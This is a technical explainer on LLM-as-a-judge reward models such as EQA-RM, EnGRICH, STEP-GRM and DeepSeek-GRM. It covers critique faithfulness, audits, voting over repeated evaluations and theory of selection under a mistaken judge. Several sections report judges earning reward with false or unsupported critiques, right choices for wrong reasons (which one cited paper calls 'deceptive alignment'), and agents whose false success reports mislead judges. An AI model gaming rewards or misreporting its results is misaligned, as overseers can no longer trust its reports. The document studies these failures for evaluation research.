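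Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 40.5% accuracy on four benchmarks after two passes through the training data with CPPO, against 38.7% with GRPO. CPPO took 39% longer, but doubling GRPO's training time raised its average only to 39.5%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. CPPO needs careful tuning, though. In smaller experiments, it averaged 38.6% with its best settings, against 34.7% for GRPO. Doubling the weight on the contrastive loss reduced CPPO's average to 35.2%, and applying the loss to every token instead of the most image-dependent half reduced it to 36.2%.

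In these experiments, the model answered mathematics and visual reasoning questions rather than judging someone else's answers. A judge like EQA-RM would need a version of the loss that works for video and for claims in a critique, such as where the chairs stand. It would also have to process each episode again in a mildly altered form and a heavily damaged one, which would probably add more computation than it does for single images.

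## Checking whether the critique supports the score

EQA-RM's rewards depend on its score and output format, not on whether its critique is true. A judge trained this way can earn full reward for a critique that is wrong or gives no reason for the score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically evaluate how faithful the critiques are.

A critique is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the score, whether or not it is true. A judge could describe a room accurately but base its score on something else, such as the length of the trace. It could also misdescribe the room and lower the score because of that mistake, in which case the critique is faithful but false. Truth and faithfulness therefore need separate tests.

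### Seven out of ten, with no fault found

The agent said the black backpack was by the chair, but the dataset's answer was by the bed. EQA-RM gave the response a score of 7, the same as the label. However, its critique mentions no errors and doesn't address whether the agent named the right piece of furniture. The paragraph after the score describes the response as "a correct deduction", and nothing in the output explains the three missing points.

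Gemini 2.5 Pro could deduct points because it had the true answer. Under the 60/40 weighting, flawless reasoning and an answer worth 5 would give exactly 7. EQA-RM had no such basis for deducting points. Its 7 may partly reflect the prompt used to create its training examples, which told the evaluator not to keep giving extreme scores such as 0 and 10. A judge that learned to avoid 10 could give 7 to an answer it found no fault with.

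The critique also calls the backpack the only significant object in the scene. The trace EQA-RM was judging mentions a red bag and a cushion on the floor, as well as a bed, a desk and a mini-fridge. In training, this evaluation would still have received the maximum reward for accuracy. If other evaluations in its group had received less, GRPO would have made the whole text more probable, including the false claim.

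### Right choices for the wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares how often models reach a right answer through flawed reasoning in mathematics and in pairwise judging. This almost never happened in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to guess the right answer. In pairwise judging, where a guess is right half the time, models frequently chose the better response but wrote a flawed critique, so a right choice is only weak evidence that the critique is sound. Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

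Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the problem by comparing models' reasons with people's. They used GPT-5 to split annotators' written explanations into separate points, asked 19 models to list their five main reasons for each choice, and had another model match the two lists one to one. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points. (A model gets no credit for a true reason that the annotators didn't mention, so this doesn't mean that the other 60% of its reasons were false.)

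One prompt requested advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. People had objected that the other response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit, and o3's critique identified both faults. o3-mini's critique included none of the four points people had made, and instead praised the preferred response's emoji and its heading, which said the ads were under 100 characters.

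Training on the final choice alone made this worse. The judge recovered 21.1% of the human points, down from 25.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the researchers multiplied the reward for the choice by a reward for matching human reasons, recovery rose to 37.2% and one-sided praise almost vanished. On creative writing, with different annotators, training on the choice alone cut recovery from 23.9% to 16.8%, while training with both rewards raised it to 25.3%. The extra reward prevented the decline on this new subject, but most of the improvement didn't carry over.

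Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work either, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues call right choices made for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually means that a model conceals its goals, but their results can be explained without any intention to deceive.

### Turning human critiques into criteria

A developer usually has human critiques for only a small part of the training data. In *EnGRICH*, 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs come with a human critique, and the other 48,000 have only a preference. The method learns what a good critique should mention from the pairs with critiques, then applies this to the rest.

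It uses two helper models during training. One reads a question and two responses and lists up to five points that a critique should cover, such as a wrong multiplication in response B. It learns to do this from points that Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model, derived from the human critiques. The other helper checks the judge's critique against the list and marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If $m$ points are covered, $u$ are missing and $e$ are misstated, the critique's quality is

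$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Suppose the list has four points, and the critique covers two, omits one and misstates one. Its quality is 4/7, or about 0.57. If it had omitted the fourth point instead of misstating it, its quality would be 4/6, or about 0.67, so misstating a point lowers quality more than omitting it.

A correct choice earns 1 + 0.5*q*, which is about 1.29 in this example, and a malformed evaluation earns −1. A wrong choice earns nothing, so the judge can't collect rewards by writing a good critique and then ignoring it. EnGRICH subtracts the group average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small differences in critique quality.

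When all eight evaluations of a pair make the wrong choice, the judge learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or misstated and asks it to try again. If the new evaluation makes the right choice, it replaces the old one. EnGRICH doesn't tell the judge which response people preferred, which should reduce the shortcuts that hinted sampling produced. But a list of one response's faults can reveal the preferred response, and the paper notes that a successful revision doesn't guarantee better evidence.

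The first helper also continues to learn from pairs without human critiques. It gets a higher reward when evaluations that made the right choice score higher on its points than evaluations that made the wrong one.

The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method. The researchers counted a critique as unreliable if GPT-5.5 judged that its main arguments matched those of the human critique with an F1 score of 0.5 or less. The first column gives the average of the paper's seven benchmark scores.

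| Version | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B judge | Right choices with unreliable critiques, Qwen3-4B | Right choices with unreliable critiques, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2% | 28.1% | 17.1% |
| No reward for critique quality | 66.9% | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| No revisions | 68.3% | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| First helper stops learning early | 66.2% | 33.9% | 23.0% |
| Critique supervision only where human critiques exist | 67.2% | 32.7% | 22.1% |

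Ordinary GRPO averaged 65.9% with the smaller judge. Extending the criteria to the other 48,000 pairs improved both the choices and the critiques, as the last row shows, but more than a quarter of the smaller judge's correct choices still came with an unreliable critique. The human critiques used for training and for this test both come from the HelpSteer3 dataset, so the result may partly reflect what its annotators tend to mention.

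The paper also tests the judges' critiques by having two other language models use them to revise responses. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of the other trained judges. But each judge also chose which two of eight candidate responses the revising model would work from, so better selection could explain part of the difference.

### Checking one criterion at a time

A judge can pick a winner first and then write reasons to fit. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed STEP-GRM to discourage this. Their judge lists criteria, marks each one as a win for response A, a win for response B or a tie, and then makes its final choice. If training rewards only the final choice, a judge that favours A can award A every criterion and still earn full reward whenever A is the correct choice.

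They therefore trained a second model, the probe, to compare two responses on a single criterion. The probe isn't given the judge's other criteria, verdicts or final choice, so it can't copy them. The judge earns up to 1 for agreeing with the probe, 1 for the right final choice and up to 0.2 for following the format. Suppose the judge prefers response A on all four criteria, correctly chooses A and follows the format, but the probe prefers A on two criteria, B on one and rates the responses equal on the last. The judge agrees with the probe on half the criteria, so it earns 0.5 for them and 1.7 in total, instead of 2.2. Unlike EnGRICH, this method gives credit for verdicts that match the probe's even when the final choice is wrong.

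A second training signal helps the judge choose its criteria. After the judge writes an evaluation, the method calculates how probable each token would have been if the judge had also seen a high-quality reference list of criteria. It then gives more weight to the tokens that the list makes more likely. The judge needs neither the list nor the probe after training.

The training data came from about 109,000 preference pairs. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote a structured evaluation of each pair, and the researchers discarded evaluations whose final choice contradicted the preference label. They used 20,000 evaluations for supervised training, 10,000 single-criterion examples for the probe and 5,000 pairs for reinforcement learning. The filter checks only the final choice, which is the weakness the paper sets out to fix, so some of the verdicts the probe learned from may be wrong.

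The researchers used Qwen3.5-Plus to compare the judge's evaluations with human feedback from HelpSteer3. "Criteria match" measures how closely the judge's criteria agree with the points people raised. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts on the criteria that matched.

| Training | Right final choice | Criteria match | Right verdict on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
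| Then reinforcement learning on the final choice | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe's reward | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM without the reference criteria | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the final choice improved the choices but made the reasons worse, as Wang, Liu and colleagues also found. The probe accounted for most of the gain in verdicts, and the reference criteria for most of the gain in matching. About a third of the full method's verdicts on matched criteria were still wrong. Final choices on standard benchmarks improved modestly. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the average over RewardBench and RM-Bench rose from 78.3 with the final-choice reward to 79.7.

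The probe doesn't have to be large. A trained 4-billion-parameter probe gave better results than an untrained one with 32 billion, which reached 78.9. A similar probe for EQA-RM could judge only whether the trace puts the backpack in the right place. It would need new labels, though, because EQA-RM's training data has one overall score per response.

### Judging a solution without its question

EnGRICH and STEP-GRM compare the judge's reasons with a reference. Another approach is to change what the judge sees and check how its output changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with four reward models that score mathematical solutions but write no critiques. They removed the question, paired solutions with the wrong questions, changed the numbers in the question, or cut out part of the solution.

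Removing the question generally changed the scores less than the other alterations did. The table shows how well two of the models chose the best of several solutions, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Llama 3.1 8B outcome model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
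| No selection, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |

The smaller model lost only 0.4 points without the question. The Llama model lost 3.0 of the 10.4 points it gained from selection, which is more than the "minor" loss the paper describes. When given the wrong question, the Llama model did worse than no selection.

Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. But a written solution usually repeats much of the question, so a judge may be able to infer the question from it. Wrong questions also make the models' judgments worse, which shows that the models use the question when they have it. The same caution applies to EQA-RM, which could give a plausible score without any frames by relying on the trace's description of the room.

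In a later stress test, *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning instead of the question. They tested five reward models that score individual steps, using 4,687 reasoning chains and changes that preserved the final answer. They distinguished inflated scores from a reduced ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The models differed clearly in their weaknesses, so a developer can't assume that two judges will fail in the same way.

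### How to audit a judge

A tester can also change the evidence and see whether the critique changes. For the backpack episode, the tester could remove the frames, replace them with frames from another room, or edit them so that the backpack lies somewhere else. Replacing frames is often more informative than removing them, since a judge may react to a missing video just because it is unusual. If the critique still calls the backpack clearly visible when no frame contains it, that claim didn't come from the frames. It also helps to evaluate the original episode several times, because EQA-RM's critiques vary even when the input doesn't. C-GRPO also uses damaged inputs, but to train the judge rather than to test it after training.

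This test can show that a judge doesn't use its evidence, but not that the critique is true or that the score depends on the critique, because the frames might affect the critique and the score separately.

**Change the critique.** The tester keeps the question, frames, trace and answer the same, inserts a different critique, and has the judge write only the score. One version might praise the agent, and another might say that the backpack is by the bed and the answer is wrong. Over $N$ episodes, the average effect is

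$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(s_i^{\text{favourable}}-s_i^{\text{critical}}\right)$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the critique has little influence on the score. A reworded critique with the same meaning serves as a control, since it should barely change the score. With EQA-RM, the tester must also replace any text before the critique. In the backpack example, that text already gives the location and endorses the answer, so the judge could base its score on that text instead of the critique.

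If inserting a different critique changes a judge's score a lot, the score can depend on the critique, but the critique may still be wrong. A judge that lowers its score after reading a false criticism is using the critique, but it is also easy to mislead. Inserted critiques may also differ from anything the judge would write, so sampling critiques from the same judge is a fairer test.

**Reviewers can check a sample of critiques by hand.** They can split each critique into factual claims and mark each claim true, false or impossible to determine. They should first see the five frames that the judge saw, then the whole video. If a claim is true of the room but the frames don't support it, the judge guessed correctly. The sample should include evaluations with accurate scores, because a benchmark can't detect bad critiques in those.

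If reviewers find 20 false claims in a random sample of 100, the estimated rate of false claims is 20%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Claims from the same critique tend to be right or wrong together, so it is better to take one claim from each of 100 critiques. Reviewers should also record important omissions, because a critique can contain only true statements and still miss the most important fault.

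They can also read critiques with the scores hidden and estimate what each score should be. For the backpack, most would probably guess well above 7. A large gap between their estimates and the judge's scores means the stated reasons don't justify the scores. But people can't tell from reading a critique whether it caused the score, so the audit also needs the second test.

### When an unfaithful critique is acceptable

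For a developer who only ranks outputs and discards the critiques, checking the scores against trustworthy labels matters more than checking whether the critiques support them. Scalar reward models can rank responses well without giving reasons. The STEP-GRM results also partly support this, since training on the final choice improved the choices even as the reasons got worse.

However, better reasons may also lead to better scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues' larger judge reached 75.7% accuracy on JudgeBench when they rewarded only its choice, and 82.0% with their combined reward. *EnGRICH* tested the same kind of reward on Qwen3-4B, which averaged 65.9%, no better than with ordinary GRPO. But that version trained on only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while ordinary GRPO used all 60,000. Matching it with a fifth of the pairs suggests that the reasons contained useful information,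 but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the training data also differed.

A critique can also be useful without being faithful. If EQA-RM's critique is right that some chairs are tucked in at the wooden desks, a developer can use that fact to repair the agent, regardless of what produced the score of 5. Someone who has to explain why one agent scored lower than another needs the critique to be both true and faithful. EQA-RM's 7 for the backpack may be accurate, but that person can't learn from its critique why the agent lost three points.

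## Sampling several critiques and combining their scores

EQA-RM gave the backpack response a 7, but it might give a 5 or a 9 on another run. The score depends on the critique it writes, which depends partly on chance. A developer can reduce the effect of chance by having the judge evaluate the same response several times and combining the scores.

The evaluations differ because a language model draws each token from a set of possible tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it writes the same critique every time. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a less probable one. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 for EQA-RM and limited each draw to the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability, which excludes very unlikely ones. Liu and colleagues used 0.5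 for DeepSeek-GRM.

Suppose five evaluations of the answer about the chairs give scores of 4, 5, 5, 8 and 9, and the label is 4. The average is 6.2, which counts as inaccurate on EQARewardBench because it is more than two points from the label. The most common score is 5, which counts as accurate. A developer could also add the scores, which ranks responses in the same order as averaging if each response has the same number of evaluations. A pairwise judge gives no scores to average, so the developer counts how often each response wins.

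Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has. If a pairwise judge picks the right response 60% of the time on a particular pair, a majority of three independent evaluations is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 33 is right about 88% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time on that pair, the same votes are right 35% and 12% of the time. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy only if the judge favors the right response on most of the uncertain pairs.

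As the semi-scalar model in DeepSeek's comparison showed, a judge whose score barely changes gains little from repetition.

### EQA-RM with 32 evaluations

Chen and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 evaluations per answer. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of evaluations, and the table shows the results for 1 and 32.

| Evaluations per answer | Accuracy, ScanNet | Accuracy, HM3D | Accuracy, overall | RMSE, ScanNet | RMSE, HM3D | RMSE, overall |
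|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.78 | 39.16 | 42.47 | 2.826 | 3.081 | 2.953 |
| 32 | 65.06 | 58.65 | 61.86 | 2.537 | 2.918 | 2.727 |

The base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, had a lower RMSE with more evaluations, but its accuracy showed no upward trend. Chen and colleagues conclude that EQA-RM benefits from repeated evaluations because of their training. That fits the arithmetic of voting, because an untrained judge may lean toward the wrong verdict as often as the right one.

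With 32 evaluations, EQA-RM is more accurate overall than all three commercial judges, and it leads the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by about two points. The paper doesn't report repeated sampling for those judges, so it appears to compare 32 evaluations with one. The lead also comes entirely from ScanNet, the collection that supplied EQA-RM's training footage. On HM3D, Gemini 2.5 Flash is still ahead by 2.6 points and GPT-4o by 1.5. EQA-RM's RMSE is much lower than theirs, although GPT-4o's reported RMSE on HM3D is too high to be consistent with its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10.

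Repeated evaluation helped least on the types of question where EQA-RM was already least accurate. On ScanNet, accuracy rose by 31.8 points for recognising objects, but by 15.3 points for judging their state and 11.8 points for spatial understanding, where it reached only 37.8%. These category figures are a rough guide at best because they are inconsistent with the ScanNet totals, as were those for single evaluations.

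### The error that averaging leaves behind

Accuracy rose by nearly half of its original value, but RMSE fell by less than 8%. To see how much more repetition could achieve, it helps to split the judge's squared error in two. One part is the gap between the label and the score that the judge would average over endless evaluations. The other is the scatter of individual scores around that average. Averaging $K$ independent evaluations divides the scatter by $K$ and leaves the gap alone:

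$$\text{RMSE}_K^2=F+\frac{V}{K}$$

Here $F$ is the fixed part and $V$ is the sampling part, both averaged over all the answers. If Chen and colleagues averaged the scores, the ScanNet figures give two equations:

$$F+V=2.826^2\approx 7.99,\qquad F+\frac{V}{32}=2.537^2\approx 6.44$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $V\approx 1.60$ and $F\approx 6.39$. The fixed part, $F$, is about 80% of the original squared error, and sampling more critiques does not reduce it. On HM3D the same calculation gives about 89%.

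The equation also predicts what other numbers of evaluations would achieve on ScanNet.

| Evaluations per answer | Fixed part | Sampling part | Predicted RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.39 | 1.60 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 6.39 | 0.40 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 6.39 | 0.20 | 2.57 |
| 32 | 6.39 | 0.05 | 2.54 |
| No limit | 6.39 | 0 | 2.53 |

Eight evaluations would bring about 90% of the improvement in squared error that 32 bring, for a quarter of the computation.

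These estimates assume that the headline results came from averaging the scores. The paper lists both averaging and majority voting without saying which one produced those results, and the equation doesn't apply to voting. The estimates also assume that the single evaluations used the same temperature as the repeated ones.

Some of the fixed part of the error may be unavoidable for any judge, because the frames don't always determine the label. If they don't show whether the annotator meant the bed or the chair, sampling another 32 critiques won't help. The rest comes from mistakes that EQA-RM tends to repeat, which better training might reduce.

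### How a small fall in error could add 19 points of accuracy

Accuracy on EQARewardBench depends only on whether a score is within two points of the label, so averaging can greatly raise or lower accuracy on answers whose scores fall near that limit. Both sets of scores below are for an answer with a label of 4.

| Four scores | Accurate scores | Average | Is the average accurate? | Mean squared error, single scores | Squared error of the average |
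|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 7, 7 | 2 of 4 | 5.75 | Yes | 4.75 | 3.06 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 of 4 | 6.50 | No | 7.50 | 6.25 |

Expected accuracy rises from 50% to 100% in the first row but falls from 50% to zero in the second, even though the squared error there improves. If single evaluations of such borderline answers are right half the time, a gain of 19 points requires the share of the benchmark that resembles the first row to exceed the share that resembles the second by about 39 percentage points.

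That is possible, but it would be unusual. If EQA-RM's errors on ScanNet followed a bell curve centred on zero, the reported fall in RMSE would raise accuracy from about 52% to 57%. On HM3D the gain would be about two percentage points, but the paper reports 19.5. Either EQA-RM's average scores cluster just inside the two-point tolerance, or the method of combining scores favours this measure. Accuracy at tolerances of one and three points would help show which, because a real improvement in judgement should appear there too.

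For comparison, if the labels were spread evenly from 1 to 10, a judge that ignored its input and always answered 5 would be accurate for labels from 3 to 7, or 50% of the time, with an RMSE of 2.92. It would beat a single EQA-RM evaluation on both measures but lose to 32 evaluations, by about 12 points of accuracy and only 0.19 points of RMSE.

The real labels probably aren't spread evenly, which can make a constant guess more accurate. If 62% of the labels were between 6 and 10, a program that always answered 8 would match EQA-RM's best accuracy. Chen and colleagues could check this by counting the labels at each score.

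### DeepSeek's votes

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-GRM repeatedly on the same responses, shuffled them before each run so that no response gained from its position, and added up each response's scores. With eight runs the totals go up to 80, so two responses that tie at 8 in one run can end up with different totals.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks from DeepSeek's comparison of designs. The first column of figures uses temperature 0, and the others use 0.5.

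| Judge | One evaluation, no randomness | One random evaluation | Eight | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | Not reported |
| Pairwise LLM-as-a-judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | Not reported |
| Critique, then a scalar head | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | Not reported |

Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-GRM's gain from eight evaluations as 2.7 points, which is correct relative to one random evaluation. But one random evaluation scores 2.0 points lower than one at temperature 0, so a developer who would otherwise run the judge once at temperature 0 gains 0.7 points from eight evaluations and 1.1 from 32. For the pairwise judge, eight random evaluations did slightly worse than one at temperature 0. The EQA-RM paper doesn't give a result at temperature 0, so it is unclear how much of its 19-point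 gain would remain against that baseline.

Reinforcement learning barely improved DeepSeek-GRM's result with one randomly sampled evaluation, but it raised the result with eight combined evaluations from 69.3 to 70.6. Having the model write its own principles also helped, since a version that didn't reached only 68.0 with eight evaluations. Liu and colleagues suggest that different runs produce different principles, so a vote reflects more considerations.

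Voting improves accuracy by strengthening a judge's existing tendency towards the right answer, so it didn't help where the judge did no better than chance. On the Python programming questions, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy was still only 49.9% with 32 evaluations.

### A second model that discards weak critiques

A plain vote gives poor critiques as much weight as good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a "meta reward model", a scalar model that rates DeepSeek-GRM's evaluations. It learned to predict whether an evaluation had given the best response the highest score. Its training examples included evaluations written by DeepSeek-GRM, so that it would learn to recognise that model's mistakes. In use, it rates all the evaluations, and only the higher-rated half count towards the totals.

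Filtering raised the average from 70.6 to 72.0 with eight evaluations, and from 71.0 to 72.8 with 32. Filtering eight evaluations therefore worked better than adding 24 more without filtering (72.0 versus 71.0). Of the 32 evaluations, keeping the best eight scored about the same as keeping the best 16 (72.7 versus 72.8), but keeping only the single best scored 71.5.

Most of the improvement on questions with checkable answers came from the subset that tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, where the filter raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.4%. Accuracy on programming reached only 50.8% with the filter. The meta reward model can pick out the better critiques, but this helps little when none of them reliably checks the code.

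The model that rates the critiques may also do some of the judging itself. It has the same base model as the scalar judge from DeepSeek's comparison, which was strong on checkable answers and weak on RMB, the helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark. When Liu and colleagues kept only the top-rated critique instead of 16, the results shifted toward that pattern. The score on checkable answers rose from 63.2 to 65.2, while the RMB score fell from 70.3 to 65.2. Keeping more critiques seems to preserve more of the generative judge's strengths.

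### Sampling compared with a larger model

Voting over 32 evaluations raised the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM's score on Reward Bench to 88.5. A 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with one evaluation. With the meta reward model, the smaller version scored 89.8 with eight evaluations and 90.4 with 32. Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling more evaluations can improve a judge more than making it larger.

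The comparison favours the smaller model, however, because the researchers lacked the resources to train the larger ones fully. The larger models had no reinforcement learning and learned from 50,000 filtered critiques instead of 186,000. Sampling doesn't necessarily take less computation, either. Thirty-two runs of a 27-billion-parameter model take more computation per token than one run of a 671-billion-parameter model would even if it used all its parameters, and as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only some of them for each token. The smaller judge does need less memory, and it can write its critiques in parallel.

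Longer reasoning worked less well than voting in these tests. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 95.6 on a sample of Reward Bench's reasoning questions but only 73.3 on its safety questions, for an overall score of 84.9.

### Different judges that make the same mistakes

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other judges would outvote one that keeps repeating an error. The researchers collected 1,019 recordings of agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers, and people labelled each recording as a success or a failure. Then 27 vision-language models judged the recordings, given the task, the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions.

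The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5% each. If three such judges made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. In practice, a vote among the top three beat the best single judge by about one point, at several times the cost.

The judges' mistakes overlap too much for the vote to do better. Sun and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 between top judges, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges with 89% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would still have a kappa of about 0.60, because both are usually right. A kappa of 0.71 implies that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong roughly a third of the time, instead of 11%. Using models from different companies hardly helps, since the average kappa across all 27 judges was 0.731 within model families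 and 0.709 between them.

In about two-thirds of all the errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task as complete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the input changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying the choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. The account was useful, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it, but an agent that wrongly reported success could mislead many judges at once.

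EQA-RM can have the same problem. All 32 of its evaluations are based on the same reasoning trace, so a confident but false description of the room can push every score in the same direction. This belongs to the fixed part of the error, which averaging doesn't reduce.

Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of recordings. They take this as a sign that the difficulty is knowing which judge to trust. For a yes-or-no question, though, the figure is weak evidence for this, because a pool of two programs, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would reach 100%.

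### Labels that change from run to run

Running a judge again at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, or about 60 to 90 of the 1,019. Overall accuracy hardly moved, because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds can ignore these changes. They matter more when the verdicts serve as training rewards, because the agent learns from each verdict separately and a changed one can reward a failure. Voting over several runs of the same judge should make the verdicts more stable, but it can't correct those that are wrong every time.

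Reasoning for longer mostly helped weak judges. It added 2.8 points for the weakest model that Sun and colleagues tested this way and 0.4 for the strongest.

They made better use of disagreement when they built a training set for their own judges. They kept a recording only if strong judges gave nearly unanimous verdicts, and discarded about 15% of the recordings. *MSRL* similarly discarded explanations that disagreed with the majority. A developer could do the same with EQA-RM by setting aside answers whose 32 scores are widely spread. This filtering removes doubtful labels, but not mistakes that all the judges share.

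Sun and colleagues therefore followed supervised training with reinforcement learning that focused on failures their judge had mistaken for successes. Together, the two stages raised a 9-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 76.7% to 86.1%. On a harder subset, where 70% of the recordings are failures, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 60.2%. Much of the gain on this subset comes from the judge becoming stricter, and a judge that rejected every recording would score about 70%. Still, the training made the judge less likely to mistake failures for successes, an error that voting had left mostly uncorrected.

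### What theory predicts when the judge is wrong

A judge with a fixed error can do more damage when it chooses among many answers. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) studied this in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* with a mathematical model simple enough to solve. In their model, $k$ is the number of candidate answers the judge chooses from, whereas $K$ above is the number of times a judge evaluates one answer.

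Each answer is a number. A generator produces $k$ candidates from a bell curve, and the judge gives candidate $y_i$ a reward of $-(y_i-\mu_R)^2$, where $\mu_R$ is the answer that the judge believes to be correct. The probability of selecting candidate $i$ is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{-(y_i-\mu_R)^2/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-(y_j-\mu_R)^2/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ here controls how strictly the selection follows the judge. It is separate from the sampling temperature a model uses to generate text. At $T=0$, the selection always picks the candidate closest to $\mu_R$, which is best-of-N selection.

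Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the generator's candidates average 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the expected squared error of the selected answer for a perfect judge and for one that scores answers as if 14 were correct, both at $T=0$.

| Candidates | Judge believes 10 | Judge believes 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
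| 100 | 0.003 | 9.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 16 |

With a few candidates, even the mistaken judge helps, because the generator's answers are too low and the judge gives higher answers better scores. With 20 candidates, it selects answers that are too high, and with 100 it does worse than no selection. As the number of candidates grows further, the selected answer approaches 14, which the judge scores highest. Averaging repeated evaluations wouldn't prevent this, because it would make the scores more consistent without moving the highest-scoring answer closer to the correct answer, 10.

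Halder and Pehlevan prove that a perfect judge's error at $T=0$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/k^2$. For loose selection, when $T$ is large, they derive an expansion whose first terms are

$$\delta\approx\Delta_T^2+s^2-\frac{C_1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)+\frac{C_2}{t^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{k}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the expected squared error, $s$ is the candidates' standard deviation and $t=T/(2s^2)$. $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_R$ are the distances from the candidates' average to the correct answer and to the judge's belief. The constants are $C_1=s^2+2\Delta_T\Delta_R$ and $C_2=C_1+\Delta_R^2$.

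When both constants are positive, the $C_1$ term is the benefit of selection and the $C_2$ term is the harm from following the judge too closely. The harm grows with $\Delta_R^2$, so the best number of candidates is finite when the judge is badly mistaken, and selection should be stricter when the judge is better. The harm also shrinks faster than the benefit as the temperature rises, so there is a best temperature for any number of candidates above two.

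In this model, a judge with a slightly wrong estimate of the answer can do better than a perfect judge. When selection is loose, the chosen answers stay close to the generator's average. The generator's answers are too low in the example, so a judge whose estimate was slightly above 10 would compensate.

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns in small language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote candidate answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged them. With a simple judging prompt, the error was lowest at a finite number of candidates and a temperature above zero. A more detailed prompt made the judge stronger and lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts, while the best number of candidates stayed about the same. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a judge trained to check each step of a solution, the error fell almost continuously as they added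 candidates.

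## Changing how detailed the evaluation is

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that users can adjust EQA-RM's "evaluation granularity", but their experiments vary only the number of samples. Running EQA-RM 32 times may give a more reliable score, but it doesn't make any of the critiques more detailed.

Part of the trouble is the word "granularity", which can refer to four different settings.

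| Setting | Coarse version for the chairs | Fine version for the chairs | What EQA-RM uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score scale | Right or wrong | A score out of 20, or a fraction such as 4.6 | Whole numbers up to 10 |
| Number of criteria | One overall judgement | Separate verdicts on the answer, the visual evidence and the logic | Two criteria, weighted 60% and 40% |
| Length of the critique | One sentence | Several paragraphs | Up to 768 tokens in training |
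| Unit judged | The whole response | Each step of the trace | The whole response |

These settings are largely independent, since a judge can give a score out of 20 with no critique, or write 500 words and end with "pass". EQA-RM's tests kept all four settings fixed. A user could still edit the prompt to ask for a single sentence or for a verdict on each step, but EQA-RM learned from 697 items in one format, and Chen and colleagues report no test of whether it follows such requests.

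### The probabilities behind a score

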